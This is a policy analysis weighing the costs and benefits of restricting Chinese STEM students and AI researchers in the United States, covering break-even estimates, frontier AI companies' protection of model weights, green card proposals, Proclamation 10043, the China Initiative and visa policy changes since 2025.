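Suppose the United States had kept out all of the roughly 36,000 Chinese STEM doctoral students whom Zwetsloot counted for 2018. If one in a thousand is a bad actor, the ban excludes 36 of them. At a stay rate of 85 percent, it also excludes about 30,600 others who would have stayed to work, or 850 for each bad actor. The ban helps the United States only if the average bad actor does more harm than 850 stayers do good. If half of the technology transfer happens anyway, through hacking or study in other countries, the threshold rises to 1,700 stayers.

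A ban helps the United States on balance only if the harm from one bad actor, measured in stayers, exceeds *s* / (*q* × *p*), where *s* is the stay rate, *q* is the share of students who are bad actors and *p* is the share of their transfer that the ban stops. This threshold does not depend on the number of students.

| Share of bad actors | Transfer stopped | Stay rate | Stayers whose benefit one bad actor must outweigh |
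|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | all | 85% | 850 |
| 1 in 1,000 | half | 85% | 1,700 |
| 1 in 1,000 | half | 50% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | half | 85% | 170 |

The result depends far more on the share of bad actors than on the stay rate. Researchers have measured stay rates with some care, but the share of bad actors is one official's guess and could easily be off by a factor of ten. Crowding out also affects the result, since every figure in the last column halves if other people would have done half of the stayers' work.

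The formula leaves out graduates who go home and lawfully use what they learned, although Zwetsloot notes that most transfer through people is legal. At an 85 percent stay rate, there are about 150 of them for each bad actor. If each harms the United States as much as one stayer helps it, the 1,700 in the second row falls to 1,550. At 50 percent, there are 500 of them, and the 1,000 in the third row falls to 500. So a large fall in stay rates could change the answer, as Zwetsloot says, but mainly because of the people who leave.

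One bad actor who helped with a nuclear warhead might outweigh 1,700 careers. The researcher Zwetsloot and Arnold mention, who allegedly hid samples from a Boston hospital in a sock, surely did not. The comparison depends on the average harm, which a few very serious cases could dominate. Anyone who agrees with Fishman that the two countries may go to war will value military technology much more than an economist would. However, Zwetsloot's test should also count what China would gain from the researchers it got back, which strengthens the case against a ban.

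On these numbers, a ban on all Chinese doctoral students would probably hurt the United States more than it helped, unless the true share of bad actors is many times Evanina's estimate or a few thefts are catastrophic. The case for openness is weaker for postdoctoral and visiting researchers. Zwetsloot himself thinks they are more likely than students to do more harm than good, because they have more access and nobody knows how many stay. ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank, similarly favors limits on Chinese postdoctoral researchers but only better screening for STEM students.

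### Staff of frontier AI companies

Zwetsloot and Arnold argue that a ban on students would miss the most serious espionage. Almost 90 percent of American research and development takes place outside universities, and they expect the most serious spying to come from senior scientists and engineers who work with sensitive or proprietary technology. But if they are right, the calculation about students can't show that a frontier AI company should give its Chinese staff the same access as everyone else.

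The possible harm is much greater in such a company because its most valuable secret may be a single set of files, whereas a university laboratory will publish most of what a student could steal. The files hold a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough computers can run the model. In April 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine AI companies that stealing weights is more like taking the finished product than taking a blueprint. The letter appears in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026).

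The senators pointed to the conviction earlier that year of a Chinese national, formerly at Google, for stealing information about the company's AI development. They also cited a 2025 report that Chinese intelligence targets ethnic Chinese people as a matter of policy and pressures those working on frontier AI abroad, especially if they have family or money in China. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) notes that the letters covered access from inside the companies as well as hacking. They asked how many Chinese nationals each company employed, how many could reach the model weights, and which jobs, if any, were closed to them. Without those numbers, nobody outside a frontier company can repeat the break-even calculation for it.

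The possible benefit is greater too. When Meta set up its superintelligence laboratory in 2025, seven of the 11 researchers Mark Zuckerberg named as joining it were born in China, according to The Star. In the same article Matt Sheehan, who led the study of the 87 researchers who stayed, argues that the benefits of hiring Chinese researchers far outweigh the risk of espionage. His data support his claim about the benefits but don't cover espionage. Helen Toner of CSET says that people see a crackdown on Chinese researchers as "a real threat to US companies' edge in AI".

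The Star's example of the danger is a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and stole details of its technology. The article doesn't say that the hacker was Chinese or had help from an employee, so the case is a stronger argument for better computer security than for a rule about staff. A rule that covered only Chinese nationals would also miss spies for other countries. *How Many Foreign Workers at US AI Firms Are Spies?* (Sexton, 2026), a post on a conservative blog, reports that OpenAI found a spy at its office, in a case that appears to involve Saudi Arabia.

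Some officials have wanted to go much further than the senators' questions. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a report that members of the Trump administration had suggested barring foreign employees from frontier models, but that industry objections kept the idea out of a June 2026 executive order. The article itself argues for checks that get stricter as an employee's access grows. Cotton's 2021 report called for fewer Chinese nationals in sensitive jobs at American companies.

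OpenAI and Anthropic take state espionage seriously enough that they have been hiring from US intelligence agencies to counter it (Constantin 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

The June order that cut Anthropic's foreign staff off from two models is weak evidence for either side. Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*), so the order does not seem to have been a response to spying by employees. ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) reports that cybersecurity executives asked the government to withdraw the order, saying it could help America's adversaries. But they were worried about everyone who had lost access to the models, not just staff.

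A company, unlike a visa officer, can also keep a researcher while closing one job to her. If only a few dozen people need to be able to copy the weights, choosing them more strictly would be somewhat inconvenient for the company and might lose it some goodwill, but it could prevent a theft whose damage would outweigh what many researchers contribute over their careers. A restriction this narrow could pass Zwetsloot's test even though a ban on students fails it. Whether it should depend on nationality is a separate question, because family ties, debts and past conduct may predict the risk better.

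The United States loses more if researchers leave because of how they are treated. In 2025 a researcher named Yao Shunyu (not the one who joined Tencent) left Anthropic, partly because its executives had publicly called China a serious security threat. He went to Google, so the United States did not lose him. If every frontier company had closed its best jobs to him, he might well have gone to China.

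## What would targeted screening look like, and does it work?

The advocates want the US government to screen people individually for visas and research funding, and to make it easier for those who pass to stay. A company does something similar when it looks at people's debts, family ties and past conduct to decide who can copy its model weights.

### Easier ways to stay

The NSCAI's boldest proposal, green cards for vetted STEM PhDs with job offers, would help Chinese-born researchers most because these green cards would not count towards the annual or per-country limits. The FBI and the intelligence agencies would vet the applicants. The commission also wanted Congress to double the number of employment-based green cards to 280,000. That would help less because the 7 percent limit per country would remain. People born in China could get about 19,600 a year instead of 9,800.

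In his October 2021 paper, Zwetsloot proposes a similar exemption for graduates with advanced STEM degrees, but an employer would still have to sponsor them. He thinks the sponsorship requirement would discourage "diploma mills", colleges that exist to sell degrees and visas. As a fallback, he suggests a small new green card category for people working in technologies important to national security. A bipartisan bill would have created up to 500 such green cards a year, but the Senate did not take it up and Congress left it out of the final defense act. Zwetsloot also wants Congress to write OPT into law, since it depends on a regulation that an administration could withdraw.

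Shorter green card queues might keep more people in the country. In *Keeping our Promises*, his testimony to Congress, Neufeld (2026) cites a study in which each extra year of waiting for a green card lowered the share of new PhDs who stayed by more than five percentage points. Chinese graduates in CSET's data faced one of the longest queues but were still among the most likely to stay, which is hard to reconcile with that finding. The effect may be smaller for them, or they may have expected the wait when they came.

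Several other proposals don't need Congress. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants to let researchers renew their visas inside the United States, as most could until 2004. Someone who travels abroad now may wait months for a renewal. Chinese researchers who are afraid to visit their families would probably benefit a lot, provided the government let them take part. IFP also proposes letting the spouses of O-1A holders work.

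Another IFP proposal, to add AI occupations to a list of shortage jobs called Schedule A, would help Chinese-born researchers less. Employers hiring for jobs on the list can skip the slow process of showing that no suitable American is available. However, the number of green cards would stay the same, so Chinese-born researchers would avoid some paperwork but still wait in the same queue.

The O-1A visa has no queue. An applicant must meet three of eight criteria. The NSCAI complained that these criteria suit professors better than engineers who have built important products but published little, and it asked the immigration service to clarify and broaden them.

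| Proposal | Can the executive branch act alone? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Green cards outside the limits for STEM PhDs | No | Not adopted |
| Double the employment-based green cards | No | Not adopted |
| Write OPT into law | No | Not adopted |
| Reissue more than 300,000 unused green cards | Lawyers disagree | Still unused in March 2025 |
| Clearer O-1A criteria | Yes | New guidance in 2022 |
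| AI jobs on Schedule A | Yes | Not on the list in March 2025 |
| Visa renewal inside the country | Yes | A pilot ended in April 2024 |

In 2024 the National Academies, which advise the government on science, also asked Congress for more green cards for experts in critical fields. But Neufeld said in his March 2026 testimony that green card limits had barely changed since 1990.

His own proposals have moved somewhat away from the NSCAI's. He supports a recommendation by the House committee on competition with China to give conditional green cards to vetted people in critical fields, but only if they are nationals of certain allied countries. He would award another small group of green cards to the highest-paid applicants. A Chinese engineer at a frontier AI company might do well under that rule, but a postdoctoral researcher at a university would not.

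### Vetting, disclosure and allies

NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) sets out its protective measures in a separate chapter. The commission wanted the president to order a special review of visa applications from graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions linked to foreign militaries or intelligence services. Anyone who deliberately hid such a tie would lose the right to enter. Consular officers would get more training, analytical help and time for each case.

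Targeted screening also requires knowing which institutions to worry about. Some Chinese military institutions send people abroad under harmless-sounding institutional names, so the NSCAI proposed a public database of organisations with a record of improper technology transfer, theft or hacking, with a right to appeal against being listed. Much of the evidence is already public. Zwetsloot notes that prosecutors have relied on photographs of Chinese scientists in uniform that anyone could find on the Chinese internet. He cites one expert's estimate that China has about 100,000 analysts studying foreign science and technology from open sources, while the US government has perhaps 100.

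The advocates also want researchers to disclose foreign jobs and funding in one standard form, so that agencies can compare applications. This can reveal a conflict of interest without anyone guessing at a person's loyalties. But agencies can enforce disclosure only for research they fund, and the federal government funds only about a fifth of American research and development. Zwetsloot therefore proposes a partnership between government, universities and companies that would collect information on threats and give advice without punishing those who ask for it. The NSCAI wanted an independent centre to do similar work. Congress adopted part of this idea in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provided for an organisation to share information on research security.

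Both also call for the United States to coordinate with its allies, since someone who fails an American check could otherwise go to a laboratory in Canada or Germany. The NSCAI calls protection against hacking "perhaps the most important and actionable layer" of research security, but visa screening cannot protect against hacking.

### A university laboratory and a company

Export controls can limit what a researcher learns after she arrives, but they affect companies much more than universities. Suppose the researcher from Wuhan works on a new way to train AI models during her doctorate. Her professor can normally teach her everything about it without a licence, because the controls exclude fundamental research, the kind scientists ordinarily publish. The *Science and Security Resource Document* from AAU, an association of leading American research universities, says this exclusion covers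 most research on campus.

Since a Reagan administration directive in 1985, the government's policy has been to classify fundamental research that is too dangerous to share. A 2019 Senate investigation suggested extending export controls to some fundamental research. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, replied that this was "neither feasible nor desirable", as Zwetsloot recounts.

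If she then joins a company that keeps its methods secret, the exclusion no longer covers her work. Letting her see controlled information may count as a deemed export to China, and her employer may need a licence first. Founding a company can be even harder. The Institute for Progress wants guidance for foreign inventors because the rules are unclear even about technology they created themselves.

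Much AI knowledge has not been on any control list. The NSCAI thought controls on algorithms would probably fail because so many people already have the algorithms. But the June 2026 order against Anthropic, which also covered the company's foreign employees, showed that the government can quickly extend controls to a particular model.

Deemed-export rules are a poor way to screen individual researchers. A green card exempts its holder from them whether or not she is trustworthy, and the rules can't stop someone from stealing what she is legally allowed to see.

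### Proclamation 10043

The most important attempt to screen out people with military ties is Proclamation 10043, which President Trump signed on May 29, 2020, before the NSCAI reported. It bars some Chinese graduate students and researchers from student and exchange visas. It applies to people who have studied at, worked for, done research for or received money from a Chinese organisation that "implements or supports" military-civil fusion, China's policy of using civilian technology to strengthen its army. It exempts undergraduates and people in fields that would not contribute to the policy.

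The proclamation does not define the organisations or the fields. *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students* (Zwetsloot, Weinstein and Fedasiuk, 2021) estimates how many students it would block by assuming that it covers all STEM fields and 11 universities already under US export restrictions. Seven of these are the "Seven Sons of National Defense", which have long had close links to China's arms industry. The universities' reports suggested that about 2,850 of their 2019 graduates went straight to the United States for further study, though the researchers had to estimate the share who went there for four of the 11 universities.

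They then raised the figure to between 3,000 and 5,000 a year to allow for people who had worked first or who had ties to other organisations. That range matches what unnamed officials had told reporters, but the part above 2,850 is mostly judgement, and the team has low confidence in it. The range equals 16 to 27 percent of the Chinese students who start graduate STEM programmes each year. Officials said the proclamation affected about 1 percent of Chinese students, but they were comparing one year's refusals with all Chinese students already enrolled, including undergraduates.

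About three quarters of the blocked students would probably be master's students. That makes the loss hard to judge, because nobody knows how many of them would have stayed.

This restriction is narrower than Cotton's ban on all Chinese graduate students in STEM because it depends on something in the applicant's own history. But having studied at a large university is weak evidence of a close tie to the army. The 11 universities had about 86,000 graduates in 2019, and Zwetsloot and colleagues point out that nobody knows how many students think about military work when they enrol. Two of the 11, both outside the Seven Sons, came under export restrictions only in December 2020, so a person could have graduated from either years before any public warning. Some laboratories at other universities also do military work, and the restriction may not cover their students.

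The proclamation's exemption for harmless fields seems to have had little effect. According to the Niskanen Center's *How will revoking Chinese student visas actually work*, officials refused people because of their institution, whether or not their field was sensitive. In practice, the proclamation looks more like a broad restriction on graduates of certain universities than targeted screening.

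Its supporters can reply that the concern goes beyond spying. Many graduates of the Seven Sons go on to work for the army or state-owned arms companies, and one who learns something useful in America and lawfully takes it home still strengthens China's military. A rule about universities may be a reasonable way to find such people, but it would be better if officials also looked at the applicant's department, supervisor and funding.

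The State Department revoked more than 1,000 visas in the first four months, and President Biden continued to enforce the proclamation, according to Higher Ed Dive. The PIE News reported on a doctoral student working on AI in transportation who had been in the United States since 2018. After she visited her family in China, officials refused her a visa to return, and she had to continue her studies remotely. The American Council on Education told the same outlet that it understood only a small number of graduate students were affected. This doesn't necessarily contradict the estimate of 3,000 or more, which includes people who never apply because they expect a refusal.

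The Migration Policy Institute reports that the United States rejected 36 percent of student visa applications from China in 2023, a record at the time. That figure covers refusals for any reason, so it doesn't measure the proclamation's effect. There seem to be no public figures on how much technology transfer the proclamation has prevented.

### Thirty-two caught, 360 wrongly flagged

Even a very accurate check flags many innocent people when few of those it examines are guilty. If one in a thousand of the 36,000 Chinese doctoral students were a bad actor, there would be 36 to find. A check that caught 90 percent of them and wrongly flagged 1 percent of everyone else would flag about 32 bad actors and 360 innocent students, so only about one in twelve of those flagged would be guilty.

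These error rates are illustrative, and nobody has published real ones for visa checks. The table shows how the result changes if the check wrongly flags more people or if there are more bad actors. In every row, the check catches 90 percent of bad actors.

| Share of bad actors | Innocent people wrongly flagged | Bad actors caught | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 32 | 360 |
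| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 32 | 1,800 |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 324 | 356 |

The first row gives the advocates a good argument against a ban. If officials refused everyone flagged, and 85 percent of the innocent people among them would otherwise have stayed, the United States would lose about 306 researchers. That is between nine and ten for each bad actor caught, compared with 850 under a complete ban.

The example also answers part of Fishman's objection that there are too many Chinese students to vet in depth, because officials would have to investigate only the 392 people flagged. If that second check again caught 90 percent of the bad actors and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the rest, 29 bad actors and 36 innocent people would remain flagged. This works only if the second check uses new evidence, because an officer who looks at the same university on the same form will repeat the same mistakes.

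Supporters of restrictions may care most about the four bad actors who get through the first check, particularly if one of them could do catastrophic damage. Screening at the border also misses people Chinese intelligence recruits later. Both are good reasons to keep checking people with access to the most sensitive work, but neither is evidence that the other 35,964 are dangerous.

Proclamation 10043 does much worse on this measure. About 18,700 Chinese students start graduate STEM programmes each year, so if one in a thousand were a bad actor, there would be about 19. Even if all 19 came from the barred universities, the proclamation would turn away roughly 160 to 270 other students for each one. That comparison is a little unfair, because it counts only spies and the proclamation is also meant to stop lawful transfer to the army. But its supporters would have to show that a large share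 of the people it turns away would have helped the Chinese military.

### The China Initiative

A person wrongly flagged by a consulate can lose a visa, but the same mistake by prosecutors can end a career. The Justice Department began the China Initiative in 2018 to fight Chinese espionage and theft of intellectual property. Several of its best-known cases against academics concerned undisclosed ties to China, not the theft of secrets, and taking Chinese money was not in itself a crime. These included the case against Charles Lieber, the Harvard chemist, whom a jury convicted in December 2021.

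Other prosecutions failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped the charges against Gang Chen, a professor at MIT, a year after his arrest. Both men were born in China, but Hu was a Canadian citizen and Chen an American one, so prosecutions under a programme concerned with the Chinese state were not limited to Chinese nationals.

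The department also arrested at least five visiting Chinese researchers in 2020 for allegedly hiding military ties on their visa applications. CSET's *U.S. doubles down on protecting university research from China*, a news article from early 2021, names one of them, Chen Song, a former visiting scholar in neurology at Stanford. Prosecutors dropped the charges against her and four others in July 2021. The NSCAI wanted to punish lying about military service on a visa form, so these should have been some of the easier cases.

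Funding agencies ran their own investigations. According to Zwetsloot, by July 2020 the National Institutes of Health had identified 399 researchers of concern and contacted the employers of 189, and 54 of those researchers had resigned or lost their jobs. We can't tell from these numbers how many had done something serious, since failing to mention a summer post in China may be deliberate deceit or a mistake on a confusing form.

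The Justice Department ended the initiative in 2022, after critics said it unfairly targeted Chinese and Asian-American researchers. In a 2021 survey, many Chinese researchers said they felt racially profiled. The fear continued after the initiative ended. In an early 2024 survey cited by Higher Ed Dive, three in five Chinese graduate students reported discrimination on campus, and more than one in ten said someone had accused them of spying. Neither survey isolates the effect of the prosecutions. But if innocent researchers leave, or stop reporting foreign ties because they fear the consequences, enforcement will have reduced both retention and disclosure.

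Something similar may be happening again. *'China Initiative 2.0'* (Seth, 2026) reports that Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who is now a defence lawyer, told a June panel there had been a "large uptick" in federal and state investigations of researchers with links to China. Officers had searched some of his clients' homes and stopped others at the border. Fisher said that most of the investigations had not led to charges. Because he is describing the cases he sees, his account is reasonable evidence that investigations have increased, but not of how many there are or how many are justified.

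### Visas since 2025

Policy in Trump's second term has mostly moved away from the targeted screening the advocates want. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke visas for Chinese students", especially those with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. The Niskanen Center estimates that applying this to all 18 technologies the government calls critical could affect more than 100,000 students from China and Hong Kong. That August Trump said he would let in 600,000 Chinese students, which was hard to reconcile with Rubio's promise.

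The administration also introduced social media checks, temporarily paused visa interviews and created a travel ban that eventually covered 39 countries, according to Insight Into Academia's *Can Universities Counteract the Assault on International Enrollment?* The State Department issued 46 percent fewer student visas to Chinese applicants between May and August 2025 than in the same months of 2017, according to a Center for Immigration Studies study cited in the Washington Examiner's *Dramatic decline in visas issued to Chinese and Indian students under Trump* (2026). The comparison spans eight years and a pandemic, so the 2025 measures can't account for all of the fall. Neufeld reports that new foreign enrolment from all countries fell 17 percent in 2025.

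In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B workers. It doesn't apply to someone who changes from a student visa inside the United States, so the researcher from Wuhan would avoid it if she took a job straight after her American doctorate. A laboratory that wanted to hire her from Beijing or Toronto would have to pay it. Between 2017 and 2022, universities and other employers outside the H-1B limit recruited 14,000 PhD holders from abroad, and Neufeld thinks the fee would probably have blocked them.

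She would still have to get through the H-1B lottery, which since 2026 has favored people who are senior in their occupation. In Neufeld's example, a mid-career acupuncturist earning $68,000 has a better chance than an early-career pediatric surgeon earning $260,000. A new AI researcher would be at the same disadvantage as the surgeon. Senator Scott's bill to abolish OPT would also take away the three years in which she could work and enter the lottery again.
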